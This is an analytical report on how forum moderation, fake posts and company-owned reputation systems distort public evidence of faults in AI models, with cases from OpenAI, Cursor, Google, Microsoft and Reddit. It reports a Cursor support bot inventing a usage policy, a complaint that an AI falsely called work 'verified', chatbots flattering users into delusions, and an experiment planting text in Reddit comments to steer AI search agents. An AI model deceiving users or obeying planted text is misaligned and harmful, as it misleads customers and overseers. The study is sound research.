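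OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse software. According to Discourse's *Understanding closed, unlisted, and archived topics*, closing a topic, often called locking, prevents new replies but leaves the topic in lists and search results. Unlisting a topic hides it from ordinary users' lists and searches and keeps search engines from indexing it, but anyone with the direct link can still open it.

Locking a thread stops users from adding evidence to it. Someone who meets the same fault a week later can press "like" but can't add that it also happens with another version of the model, which might have pointed to the cause. Unlisting a thread is close to deleting it, because a user who searches the forum for the same problem won't find it, and neither will a researcher who collects topics from the forum's lists.

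Deleting a topic on a Discourse forum hides it from the public but leaves it in the database, where administrators and moderators can still list and read it. In a discussion that rodrigofarcas began on Discourse's own forum, some people thought the software eventually erased deleted topics. Others corrected them, including one who had found deleted topics going back to 2010.

Merging keeps the posts but moves separate reports into one thread, so ten titles in a list become one. *The MEGATOPIC*, also on Discourse's forum, warns that readers of a very long topic must work out for themselves what happened in the middle, unless someone reads and summarizes it all.

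Moderation also keeps some reports from ever reaching the forum. A moderator may redirect a user to email support or a chat server, where the public can't follow the case. A banned user can't report anything else on the forum, including faults unrelated to the ban. Users who expect moderators to remove a complaint may not write it.

| Action | What outsiders can still read | What the developer can still read |
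|---|---|---|
| Locking | The thread up to that point | The same |
| Unlisting | The thread, with a direct link | The thread |
| Deletion | Nothing, except copies elsewhere | The thread, if the software keeps it |
| Merging | The posts, inside a longer thread | The same |
| Redirecting | At most the original post | The new report, if the user sends one |
| Ban | Earlier posts, if moderators leave them up | Earlier posts, but no new ones |
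| Self-censorship | Nothing | Nothing |

When a complaint is missing from a company-run forum, another customer might have hidden it, so its absence doesn't prove that the company removed it. On Mozilla's Discourse forum, long-standing members can close, unlist and merge topics, and members one level below them can immediately hide a newcomer's post by flagging it as spam. Only moderators and administrators can delete topics or suspend users. Other forums can set different rules.

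### Good reasons for removing a fault report

Spam is the easiest case, because a forum full of it would be useless, but privacy is harder. The OpenAI Developer Community tells users not to post personal details, access tokens or API keys, which are passwords that let a program use an account. Leaving a key on a public page could cost its owner money. But the best evidence of a fault is often a complete session log, which may well contain such secrets. The forum asks for "sanitized" logs, and a user who doesn't know how to clean one may post a vague description instead.

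Reports about dangerous instructions create a similar conflict. To prove that a model explains how to make a weapon, a user would have to post some of the explanation. A moderator should remove that post, even though it would be among the most important on the forum. In a related case, a user of OpenAI's forum claimed to know of security weaknesses in the site, and a moderator reasonably opened a private conversation so that the user could describe them there.

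That exchange took place in *Important topic has been hidden (Bots and Fake Accounts on the community...)*, which began with a question about why a topic had disappeared. A moderator explained that its author had accused real people of being bots. Protecting members from false accusations is a good reason to hide a topic. But in a later reply, a moderator checked two examples of suspected spam and found that one was mistaken and the other "a good catch", so someone who accuses members unfairly can also be right about a fault.

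OpenAI's guidelines also prohibit profanity, insults and posting the same thing in several categories. A user who has lost a week's work is more likely than a satisfied one to swear, or to post everywhere hoping someone answers. So a moderator who applied these rules evenly would still remove complaints more often than praise.

The last common reason is relevance, and it has caused many of the arguments on OpenAI's forum.

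### The bot on OpenAI's forum

*Discourse AI*, a post by someone who had watched the system at work, describes how a bot using a language model sorted newcomers' posts on OpenAI's forum. About 5% of posts from new users came from people who thought they could ask ChatGPT questions there. The bot classified each new user's first post as "ok" or "bad". If the post was bad, it moved it to the ChatGPT category, tagged it "lost-user", added a prewritten reply and unlisted it. The author thought the bot helped moderators significantly, but also showed one post that it had probably misjudged.

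An early version of the bot's instructions told it to reject posts written entirely in a language other than English, posts it had extreme difficulty understanding, and posts that looked like a random conversation with ChatGPT. The author expected the final version to differ. Under the early version, the bot would have hidden a report written in Urdu about a fault in the model's Urdu. It might also have hidden a post from a confused or distressed person who wrote to the forum as if it were the chatbot. Both kinds of user are already rare on developer forums.

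OpenAI's list of topics with the "lost-user" tag includes several that look relevant to a developer forum. One is about connecting models to sensitive data, another about spelling errors in languages other than English, and a third is titled "A non devs brainstorm about Ai safety". The tag doesn't prove that these topics stayed hidden. Ordinary users can't see unlisted topics in lists, so moderators may have restored the ones that appear there and left the tag in place.

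The bot also distorts counts of topics over time. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) used the forum to study developers' problems and found spikes in new topics around the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the GPT Store. Launches attract newcomers, and a bot that unlists newcomers' posts would flatten the spikes in any count of listed topics.

### Complaints about moderation at OpenAI

In *Why is OpenAI Community quietly unlisting legitimate technical feedback?*, a user alleged that administrators were hiding well-founded criticism of ChatGPT. The user then added that the forum had unlisted this post too and scheduled it for deletion within 24 hours. The thread contains no copies of the other hidden posts, so readers can't check whether they were well founded or what rule they broke.

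An automatic notice calls the post off-topic and tells its author that "The ChatGPT team doesn't monitor this forum." It directs people to Discord or the help centre and invites them to flag the post if the bot has made a mistake. The notice supports the claim that an automatic system acted on the post, but the stated reason was relevance, which could also have applied to a post praising ChatGPT.

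A reply in *Closing User Feedback Posts Isn't a Solution* defends the policy. It describes the forum as a volunteer-run service for a million developers and argues that volunteers lack the time to handle problems from about 700 million ChatGPT users. Keeping those problems out is meant to give developers a clearer voice within OpenAI. The workload argument is fair, but the user who complained had already pointed out that support tickets are private and Discord is noisy, whereas forum posts stay visible and others can add to them.

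The notice was also too discouraging. In *Feedback on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1*, someone signing as Ruth told users that their comments had gone to colleagues and that "threads like this are useful signal". In *Longer context windows, GPT for creatives, and better project integration*, a thread by Dmav522, someone signing as Avinash promised to pass a complaint about ChatGPT's conversation limits to the engineering and product teams. At least some feedback about ChatGPT seems to have reached OpenAI through a forum that its ChatGPT team supposedly did not monitor, and people who believed the notice would not have posted that feedback.

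OpenAI's *About the ChatGPT category* now welcomes bug reports about the app, and users' complaints have shifted to locked topics. Of 29 threads on OpenAI's list of feedback about the forum, all last active between late July and late November 2026, 12 have titles that complain about closed topics or ask staff to reopen them. Another objects to a merge. One title asks why topics in the ChatGPT category close automatically after 24 hours. People use the feedback list to complain about the forum, so the proportion doesn't show how often moderators close topics elsewhere. But if topics do close after a day, users who encounter an intermittent bug on Thursday can't add to a report from Monday.

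*Why are support cases and feedback threads being closed?* is the longest of these arguments, with 54 replies. Its author felt that staff closed every other complaint about charges, usage limits or the GPT-5.6 Sol model within a day or two. Others alleged that moderators had deleted legitimate feedback or banned people for it. Mark G., replying for support, said staff may close a topic after sending it to the right team, to keep the details together. He said this doesn't mean they have rejected the problem, but acknowledged that staff might sometimes mistake an individual support problem for general feedback.

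sasqwatch53, in *Original bug thread locked after support promised follow-up, but case was closed*, described what can happen next. Staff had locked a thread about a fault in ChatGPT's writing blocks because support was taking over. According to sasqwatch53, support then closed the case without solving the problem and closed a second case as a duplicate. Mark G. replied that the team was actively working on it, closed the new thread as well, and promised further updates by email. Whatever support found, other users with the same fault would not learn it from either thread.

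Some users say that support loses cases too. OpenAI's list of support threads from autumn 2026 includes two titles about tickets that close automatically. Redirecting private cases can also hide a public problem. Another thread on the list is titled "Another false-positive ban wave? Same pattern as June". The title alone doesn't show that such a wave took place, but if an automated safety system wrongly bans hundreds of people, outsiders ought to be able to see the pattern across their private appeals.

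One of the 30 titles on that list reports false claims that work was "final" or "verified", much like the coding assistant's false success message in the earlier example. This report remained visible among threads about lockouts, verification codes and missing credits.

Users also disagree about how much criticism the forum allows. One wrote that people "have to be careful" because moderators might close threads, delete posts or ban users over anything negative. Another answered that the forum always has threads full of negative comments, including the one they were in, and that critics only need to be "nuanced". Both remarks could encourage self-censorship. Someone who can't explain a fault calmly and precisely in English might reasonably decide not to try.

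### Cursor and the invented policy

In April 2025, the Cursor code editor kept logging out some people who used it on more than one computer. When one of them contacted support, an AI called "Sam" replied by email that Cursor was designed for one device per subscription, a policy it had made up.

The user posted about this on Hacker News and Reddit, and others began announcing cancellations. Moderators then locked the Reddit thread and removed the original post, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *Amazing things are happening with “vibe” coders* (Jae, 2025). The report refers only to "moderators", and it isn't clear whether any of them worked for Cursor, so it would be wrong to count this as a case of a developer deleting criticism.

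In the Cursor case, moderators removed a true report. The post had exposed both a software fault and an AI support bot that gave customers false information about usage policy in the company's name. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes the reply that Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, posted on Reddit: "We have no such policy". Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, adds that Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

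The story had already spread by the time the post was removed, so eWeek could still quote Sam's email from what it called a "now-deleted Reddit post". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists three news reports on the case, but not the user's own post. Readers can learn from these reports what Sam wrote, but not what everyone in the Reddit thread had experienced. A less newsworthy fault would probably have attracted no reporters, and removing the post would then have removed most of the public evidence.

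Cursor's forum now has a moderation bot, and *Cursor Mod-bot overbearing* quotes one of its notices from 2026. According to the notice, the forum team can't investigate login problems because it has no access to the login systems, and Cursor has unlisted the thread "to keep the forum organized". The notice directs the user to email support and to keep writing even if nobody there has answered. The person who quoted the notice alleges that the bot kept stopping a real bug report, but doesn't include the report.

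The rule makes sense for someone who has lost a password, but it would work badly if the events of April 2025 happened again. The bot might classify a post about unexpected logouts as a login problem, hide it and send its author to email support, which is where the false policy came from. Truell corrected the policy only after users had discussed it in public.

### Allegations against Google and Microsoft

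In 2026, users of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, complained on Google's developer forum that the company had sharply reduced their usage limits. One thread, *People are complaining because they "still" care*, alleges that most such complaints either failed to post or soon disappeared. Another, *Moderators why are you deleting posts related to quotas being depleted?*, makes the same accusation. Neither thread shows a deleted post or a notice from a moderator.

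Other users doubted the complaints. One thought many came from people who had switched between accounts to keep getting free access, although Google's response had also locked out legitimate customers. Another, on the expensive Ultra plan, had noticed no recent problem with usage limits.

Both accusing threads stayed up long enough for people to reply, so Google's moderators did not remove every complaint. But this is weak evidence of how many they did remove. If moderators take down 80% of complaints, each independently of the others, there is still an 89% chance that at least one of ten will survive. The same limitation applies to the hostile thread that an OpenAI user cited as proof that the forum tolerates criticism.

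Windows Latest's *Microsoft gets tired of Microslop, bans the word on its Discord* (2026) reported that a filter on Microsoft's Discord server for Copilot, its AI assistant, blocked any message containing "Microslop", a mocking name for the company. Only the sender saw that the message had failed. After the outlet publicised the filter, users evaded it by replacing a letter with a zero. Microsoft then hid the message history in parts of the server and stopped many people from posting. PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word 'Microslop' in its Copilot Discord server* reported that when its writer logged in later, people could post again and were using the nickname freely.

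Microsoft said spammers had been flooding the server with walls of text, so it had added temporary filters and then locked the server while it improved its protection. That may be true, and a nickname is not evidence of a fault. But the filter blocked any message containing "Microslop", so it would have blocked a bug report like "Microslop deleted my calendar" while allowing polite messages that had nothing to do with the product. Hiding the history also made every earlier bug report in those channels inaccessible until Microsoft restored it.

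Moderators who work for a developer don't always remove criticism. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a subreddit for the chatbot app Character.AI that the app's creators help to moderate. Its top posts included "Character ai is dead", and a feedback thread started by employees had about 1,000 comments, almost all of them negative. Collecting comments about a new model in one place made it obvious that many users hated it, but someone looking for a report of a single dangerous answer would have had to read through all of them.

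### The posts r/accelerate removed

Some posts show a fault in a chatbot even though the user isn't complaining about it. The volunteer moderators of r/accelerate, a subreddit that favours AI progress, announced that they had been quietly banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quotes a moderator who put the total at "over 100", had seen an increase that month, and blamed chatbots that flatter unstable people.

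The moderators' reasons were understandable, since such posts can take over a community and attention from strangers may make the poster's condition worse. But the posts were also evidence of a harm that developers find hard to detect, because users who adopt false beliefs often keep rating their conversations highly, as Sharma and colleagues found. On r/accelerate, people who may have been such users were describing their beliefs publicly without being asked.

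The number of bans can't show how common such delusions are. The moderators were not making medical diagnoses, the announcement didn't compare the bans with the number of people posting, and some of those banned may have held similar beliefs before they used a chatbot. The monthly increase could also mean that moderators had started looking for these posts. A safety team would still want to know which models the people had used, how long they had talked to them and whether the models had encouraged the beliefs, and the original posts might have included some of this information. The bans also prevented the banned users from reporting on the subreddit that they had recovered or become worse.

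OpenAI's bot might have hidden similar posts. Its early instructions also required it to reject speculative content with no clear connection to OpenAI's work, and a long message about a cosmic discovery would probably have fit that description.

### How removal changes the numbers

None of these cases shows what share of complaints moderators remove, or whether they remove criticism of a product more readily than equally rude praise. A calculation can still show how much these unknowns matter.

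In the example with 10 million users, 1% of users encountered a fault, but 5.4% of the month's posters had encountered it (1,089 of 20,000). Suppose that each poster wrote one post, that those affected wrote about the fault, and that moderators remove 80% of the fault posts and 5% of the others. About 218 fault posts and 17,965 others remain, so 1.2% of the visible posts are about the fault.

The estimate from the moderated forum is very close to the true figure of 1%, but only by accident. Affected users were about 5.7 times as likely to post as other users, but moderators left up only 20% of their posts, compared with 95% of other users' posts, a ratio of about 0.21. Multiplying 5.7 by 0.21 gives 1.2, so the two errors almost cancel. By Meng's measure, moderation raised the effective sample size from five people to about 2,500. A monitor who didn't know both the posting rates and the removal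 rates would have no reason to trust the estimate.

The results vary widely with the share of fault posts that moderators remove, even if they always remove 5% of other posts. The last column uses the earlier example of a new fault that 500 people have encountered.

| Fault posts removed | Fault posts still visible | Share of visible posters | Chance of no visible report from 500 affected users |
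|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,035 | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 545 | 2.9% | 7% |
| 80% | 218 | 1.2% | 34% |
| 95% | 54 | 0.3% | 76% |

If moderators remove posts at the same rate regardless of topic, the estimate stays at 5.4%, and detection suffers little unless the rate is high. If they remove 80% of fault posts, the estimate looks good, but the chance of seeing no report of the new fault rises from about 0.4% to 34%.

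These probabilities hold only if moderators decide about each post separately. A bot applies the same rule to every post. If that rule removes posts about a certain fault, all 500 people could report the fault and the public would see none of their reports.

Moderation distorts trends most when moderators change their behaviour at the same time as the model changes. Suppose the fault becomes twice as common, so that 2,178 affected users post about it. Moderators respond to the near-identical complaints by removing 95% of them. Only 109 remain, and the visible share falls from 1.2% to 0.6%. An outsider would conclude that the fault had become half as common. This could plausibly happen, because posts look more like duplicates as more people report the same fault.

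### What the developer can still read

A developer can keep the posts it removes. Discourse keeps deleted topics, and moderators can open unlisted ones. In the example, a developer that also read the removed posts would have all 1,089 reports in the first month and 2,178 in the second, so it would see that the fault had doubled. Its estimate of how common the fault was would still be about five times too high, but moderation would no longer affect the estimate or the trend. The chance of missing the new fault would return to 0.4%. Reading even a random half of the removed posts would reduce that chance from 34% to about 4%.

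The damage to the developer depends on whether its safety staff see the removed posts or only the public page. Even people with access to those posts may not look at them. *Discourse AI* notes that moderators can't find unlisted topics through search and have to browse them by category and tag, or type a special address. On OpenAI's forum, many of the people who can do this are volunteers who were trying to clear away irrelevant posts. The bot hid topics because they had no value to developers using the site, and a safety team would need to judge them by a different standard.

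The staff replies on the forum are mildly encouraging. Mark G. said support may close a topic once it has sent the case to the appropriate team, which would mean someone had read it first. Ruth and Avinash also promised to share feedback with colleagues. But all of these replies concern topics that people had noticed. They don't show that anyone at OpenAI reads what the bot has unlisted, or that support tells a safety team when a bug report describes a model misleading its user.

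Reading removed posts also can't recover reports that nobody wrote. If half of the affected users stayed silent because they expected moderators to delete their complaints, the developer would have 545 reports to read instead of 1,089. The chance that none of the first 500 people affected would report the new fault would rise from 0.4% to about 7%, even if moderators deleted nothing. Bans and blocked messages can have the same effect, as can redirecting users to support if they never write to it.

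People outside the company can't see the removed posts unless the developer shares them or publishes a log of removals. When the fault doubles in the example, the developer's database holds 2,178 reports of it, while journalists, researchers and regulators can find 109.

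## Fake and coordinated posts

A post that moderators leave up may not come from who it seems to. Review manipulation occurs when an interested party makes or buys posts or votes and passes them off as those of ordinary users. A company may do this to praise its own product, attack a rival's, or get more people to see a post. An employee who praises the product but says who they work for is only advertising.

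Open campaigns by real users are not manipulation, even when the users coordinate. The people who posted under #keep4o were customers asking to keep a model. Some may have copied one another, but a developer would be wrong to discard their posts as fakes.

### How common faking is in other markets

Researchers can seldom tell whether a particular review is fake, because a competent faker imitates a real customer. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, avoided the problem by comparing the same hotels on two websites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night through the site in the previous six months. Fakes should therefore appear mainly on TripAdvisor. The researchers also predicted that a company with many hotels would cheat less than the owner of a single independent hotel, because getting caught at one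 hotel would put all the company's hotels at risk.

The differences between the two sites across 2,931 hotels mostly fitted these predictions. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven extra favourable reviews on TripAdvisor compared with a chain hotel with a large owner (the average hotel had 120 reviews in total). A hotel within half a kilometre of such an independent hotel had about six more one- and two-star reviews than a hotel with no neighbours.

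TripAdvisor's users may simply like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain the favourable reviews. That preference is a much weaker explanation for the unfavourable reviews, since few guests would mark a hotel down because of who owns the hotel next door. The method also measures only differences between types of hotel, so it would detect no fakes if every hotel posted the same number.

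Luca and Zervas (2016) treated the reviews that Yelp's software filters out as probable fakes. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) reports that Luca and Zervas found more of these reviews for restaurants that were independent, had low ratings or had many close competitors. The software presumably filters out some honest reviews too, so these results partly reflect Yelp's filtering criteria.

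Research assistants working for He and colleagues joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers looked for reviewers, and recorded about 1,500 products over nine months. In 2020 there were about 23 such groups on a typical day, each with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests a day. Many sellers and reviewers belonged to several groups. A reviewer bought the product, waited about ten days, posted a five-star review and then received a refund through PayPal. About 15% of products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24.

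Amazon marked these reviews "Verified Purchase" because the reviewers really had bought the products. For the same reason, the comparison Mayzlin and colleagues made between hotel sites would not have worked here.

Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021), in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work*, report that after a seller bought fake reviews, the product's average rating rose by 0.16 stars and its weekly reviews went from five to ten. The rating fell back within two to four weeks. Amazon eventually deleted roughly half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time the sellers had benefited. To check that the reviews had caused the extra sales, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before this period gained little from them, and their products sold worse than those of sellers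 who had bought at other times.

Some false reviews have no commercial motive. *Reviews without a Purchase* (Anderson and Simester, 2014) studied a clothing company that was the only seller of its own products and could match reviews to purchases. Kellogg Insight's *Good Customers, Bad Reviews* (2013) reports that about 5% of more than 300,000 reviews had no matching purchase, and that the people who wrote them were twice as likely as other reviewers to give the lowest rating. More than 12,000 of these people were among the company's best customers. They had made over 150 purchases each on average, and they kept buying afterwards.

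Anderson and Simester think these customers were trying to manage the brand. Their reviews often contained phrases such as "carry more" and "go back to", which make sense as requests to the company but not as advice to shoppers. Loyal users of an AI model may similarly call a new version worse before they have used it much, because they dislike the developer's direction. A long history on the forum shows that someone is a real customer, but not that they have experienced the fault they describe.

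### When fake posts destroy information

Fake posts do not always make a forum less informative. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) models firms that pay to post anonymous praise of their own products. In the model, the effect on how informative the forum is depends on whether firms with better products post more or less of this praise than other firms.

In this invented example, honest users would rate a good product 7 out of 10 on average and a bad one 5. The last column shows how many honest posts a reader would need to tell the two apart, compared with a forum without fakes, if the distortion stayed the same however many people posted.

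| Who fakes more | Good product | Bad product | Gap | Honest posts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fakes | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| The good firm | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.44 times as many |
| Both equally | 8 | 6 | 2 | The same |
| The bad firm | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 16 times as many |

If the firm with the better product posts more fakes, readers benefit because the products become easier to tell apart. Dellarocas shows that this can happen if an extra fake post is worth more to firms with better products, for instance because satisfied customers buy again. If it is worth more to firms with worse products, the products become harder to tell apart.

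Firms can also waste money on faking. In the row where both fake equally, readers who know about the faking subtract a point from each product's average. If the good firm stopped, its average would fall to 7, and readers would still subtract a point and take the product for a 6. So both firms keep paying just to be judged correctly. Dellarocas calls this a "rat race" and finds that, in many settings where honest opinions are precise enough, firms of every type would be better off if nobody could fake.

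*Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) presents a rival model in which firms spend more on promoting inferior products and consumers are worse off. Later evidence from Amazon mostly supports this model. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, which suggests that buyers had been misled about quality.

In a newer model by Yasui, consumers can gain from manipulation if they expect it and adjust for it, but if they take ratings at face value, strong competition can increase the faking and leave them worse off. Readers of an AI forum are closer to the second case. Even those who suspect fake posts don't know how much to adjust for them, because nobody has measured how much of the praise or criticism is fake.

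### Planted posts on Reddit in 2026

Companies now have another reason to fake posts, because chatbots repeat what they find on forums. In May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators blamed companies for planting posts to influence chatbots' answers. A moderator later told 404 Media about a suspicious thread in which someone had asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app. Once the thread had attracted comments, the poster added a link to the app, "since people keep asking". The moderator believed that the app's makers had staged the thread and used bots for some of the comments.

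When moderators banned the whole subject because of fake posts, they also shut out honest safety reports. A real customer who became ill after taking a peptide could no longer start a thread about it there.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes an experiment by three Cornell University researchers on AI agents that search the web and write a summary with citations. The researchers added a sentence recommending a restaurant called Sol Azteca to the end of a Reddit comment about food in Austin. When they asked for the best Mexican restaurants near the city, the agent recommended Sol Azteca and linked to the thread. Adding about 13 words was often enough to get a recommendation. The researchers changed the text on its way to the agent to avoid polluting the real site, so the experiment doesn't show how often Reddit's moderators would have caught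 such comments before an agent read them.

A developer that uses a model to summarise its forum could have the same weakness. If someone planted a sentence like "most users agree the file deletion problem was their own mistake" in a few comments, it might end up in the weekly summary as a finding. The Cornell experiment tested recommendations, not summaries of complaints, so this is only a plausible risk.

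Fake posts are also cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a blog post, quotes a seller's price of two cents per upvote and estimates that 40 cents' worth would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots cite. The text may cost even less. If a model charged $10 for a million tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill, a 150-word post of about 200 tokens would cost a fifth of a cent. Most of the money would go to obtaining accounts that look real. The Amazon sellers, by comparison, gave away a product for each review. He and colleagues explain that the sellers wanted convincing reviews from real shoppers because Amazon's software was more likely to catch bots and writers with poor English. Language models now write fluent English, and one of the Cornell researchers told 404 Media that it is hard to tell a planted comment from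 a real one by its content.

Detecting fake posts by their writing style was already unreliable. Mayzlin and colleagues discuss an earlier study that paid people to write fake hotel reviews and found that they described the hotel's layout less precisely than real guests did. But these writers had never been to the hotels. A hotel employee could describe the layout accurately, just as someone with an account can describe an AI product's menus in detail.

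The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit looks for suspicious accounts at sign-up and uses language models to find coordinated behaviour. Reddit said that it caught 25,000 "spammy" posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026 and that users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier. Chen (2026), in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, says the fall was from the previous quarter, and adds that Reddit cancels nearly two million fake votes a day. These figures describe the fakes that Reddit found and don't measure how many it missed.

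Another approach is to look at who posts together. One of the Amazon researchers explains in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* that sellers have to buy reviews from a fairly small group, so products with bought reviews share an unusually large number of reviewers. The method would work less well against someone who creates new accounts for each campaign.

### Who gains from a false alarm or a buried report

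These studies and news reports are about hotels, restaurants, shops and supplements, so they don't show how often people manipulate forums about AI models. They are more useful for predicting who would have a reason to do it.

A developer benefits when a true report of a fault disappears. On its own forum it can remove the report, so it does not need fake accounts. It would have more reason to fake posts on an independent subreddit, where it cannot remove reports. But a large AI company, like the hotel chains, would lose a great deal of trust if someone exposed it. A start-up that resells access to one model, or a marketing agency paid for each favourable mention, has less to lose, like the owner of a single hotel.

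Rivals gain from false reports of problems with a developer's product. Two coding assistants are close substitutes, like neighbouring hotels, so a customer who leaves one may well sign up for the other. People who have bet that the developer's shares will fall and angry users it has banned also gain.

For safety, the most worrying posters are people who want to misuse a model. They gain if a report of a working jailbreak stays buried, because the developer then doesn't fix it. They also gain from false complaints about safeguards, because the developer may loosen a filter if enough people claim that it keeps blocking harmless chemistry homework. A few dishonest complaints would be hard to spot because users also make such complaints honestly, as many appear to have done in the r/OpenAI thread about GPT-5.1.

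Creating a false alarm takes far fewer fake posts than hiding a real fault among unrelated ones. In the earlier example, 1,089 of 20,000 posters, or 5.4%, had encountered a fault. Doubling that share would take about 1,200 fake complaints, while halving it would take 20,000 fake posts about other things. Even then, all 1,089 real reports would still be there for a safety team to find.

An easier way to suppress a report is to down-vote it or get it hidden. Down-votes may not achieve much, since other readers corrected them in the experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor. On some Discourse forums, though, an established member can hide a newcomer's post at once by flagging it as spam, so a few established fake accounts could do real damage.

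Fake reports can also keep a safety team from seeing genuine ones. Suppose the team has time to check 20 reports a week and receives exactly 20, all genuine. If someone adds 180 plausible fakes and the team picks 20 reports at random, each genuine report has only a 10% chance of being checked. At the price assumed above, the text of the 180 fakes would cost 36 cents.

Developers can guard well against invented reports by asking for a request ID and comparing it with their own records, since someone who never had the conversation can't supply a valid one. Someone who provokes a bad answer and posts only the end of the conversation is harder to deal with. The developer can look up the beginning, but other forum readers can't.

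### The cost of requiring proof of use

A forum could accept reports only from people who prove they have used the product. Expedia required a booking paid for by credit card, which made fakes expensive and let the site identify who had posted them. On Amazon, sellers got round the requirement by refunding the purchase. Many chatbots are free, so a faker could prove they had used one just by opening an account and typing a question. Requiring proof that the reported conversation took place is a much stronger check, because each fake then needs its own conversation in the developer's records.

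Either requirement would also exclude people with something true to report. Some people harmed by a model have never used it, so they have no account or request ID. They include the recipients of the manipulative romantic messages that Sharma and colleagues found Claude writing, and people whose photographs someone else has turned into fake nudes. Others have used the model but have strong reasons to stay anonymous. An employee may have broken the firm's rules by pasting in a client's documents, and someone who found a jailbreak by trying it may expect a ban. A person in crisis may not want any company to connect their name to the conversation.

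Suppose a channel receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 are fake, and then starts to require proof that stops 90% of the fakes.

| Type of report | Without proof | With proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 100 | 10 |
| Genuine, from users willing to be identified | 810 | 810 |
| Genuine, from users who need anonymity | 60 | 0 |
| Genuine, from people who never used the model | 30 | 0 |

The share of genuine reports rises from 90% to almost 99%, so the channel looks much better, but the developer no longer hears from anyone harmed by another person's use of the model. The rule is probably worth having for estimating how many users have met a common bug, but it seriously weakens the detection of harm to third parties, because those 30 reports may have been the only ones. A developer could avoid some of this loss by labelling unverified reports and still reading them.

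Keeping names off the public page would help people who fear other readers, but not those who fear the developer, since the developer would be checking the proof. People who fear the developer would need someone else to confirm that the conversation was real.

Reddit asks accounts to show that a person is behind them only when it finds them suspicious. This keeps most users anonymous, but an honest person who creates an account to describe one terrible experience can look much like a newly made fake. On TripAdvisor, 23% of reviews came from people who had posted only once, and these reviews were more extreme than the rest. Mayzlin and colleagues caution that this doesn't make them fake, because an unusual stay can prompt someone to write their first review. The Amazon sellers recruited only people who already had a history of reviews, so a check aimed at newcomers would have missed these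 reviewers.

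## Companies that host judgments of their own products

In a platform-owned reputation system, a company collects, displays and governs ratings of transactions it profits from. Airbnb, for example, collects guests' ratings, decides how to display them, and takes a fee from each booking. An AI developer that runs a forum about its own model has similar control and a similar financial interest. Research on marketplaces suggests that ratings can become less informative under these conditions, even if the company deletes none of them.

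### Why owners want high ratings

People hesitate to rent a stranger's flat because they can't tell beforehand whether the host has skimped on cleaning. According to *Reputation, Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms*, marketplaces created feedback systems to overcome this kind of uncertainty. High ratings reassure buyers, and the marketplace earns money when they buy, so hiding a bad rating may increase its income in the short run.

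Misleading ratings can cost a marketplace's owner money later, because the owner gains from high ratings only as long as buyers have good reason to believe them. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers, in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, cite research showing that eBay buyers who have a bad experience with one seller are less likely to return to eBay. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, which combines an experiment on Amazon shoppers' beliefs with a model of demand, estimates that fake reviews ultimately harm Amazon as well as its customers.

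### Airbnb's 4.7 stars

Zervas and his co-authors compared Airbnb's ratings with those on the travel site TripAdvisor. The table gives their figures for 2015.

| Type of listing | Average rating | Share rated 4.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb properties | 4.7 | 94% |
| TripAdvisor holiday rentals | 4.6 | 84% |
| TripAdvisor B&Bs | 4.2 | 56% |
| TripAdvisor hotels | 3.8 | 26% |

Airbnb's average rating is almost a full star higher than that of hotels, but most of this gap probably isn't due to who runs the website. Among properties listed on both sites, the averages differed by just 0.1 stars, although 14% more of these properties had at least 4.5 stars on Airbnb. People may also judge a private host more kindly than a hotel, whichever site they use.

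Zervas and colleagues could not explain the remaining gap. Airbnb hosts also rate their guests, so guests might avoid criticism for fear of a bad rating in return, but an earlier experiment on Airbnb found this effect was small.

Properties listed on both sites also ranked differently on each. The researchers compared the rankings in four US cities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In 2015 it ranged from 0.05 in San Diego to 0.33 in Los Angeles. One likely reason is that both sites rounded average ratings to the nearest half star, so nearly all of the Airbnb properties had 4.5 or 5 stars and were hard to distinguish by rating.

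Written reviews can be useful even when star ratings are not. *Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation* (2025) found that Airbnb listings in 34 US markets still typically had between 4.5 and 5 stars, but that the text of their reviews helped predict later changes in the displayed rating.

### Reputation inflation

Reputation inflation occurs when average ratings rise without a matching rise in quality. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines this on a large website where employers hire freelancers. Between the start of 2007 and May 2016, the average rating for a job rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars, and the share of jobs with a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose on the four other marketplaces for which the researchers had data.

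Public ratings might have risen because the freelancers improved, so the researchers looked for other evidence of employers' satisfaction. For a time, the website had also asked employers for a private rating, which it didn't show to the freelancer or future employers. Private ratings fell during this period, while public ratings of the same jobs rose.

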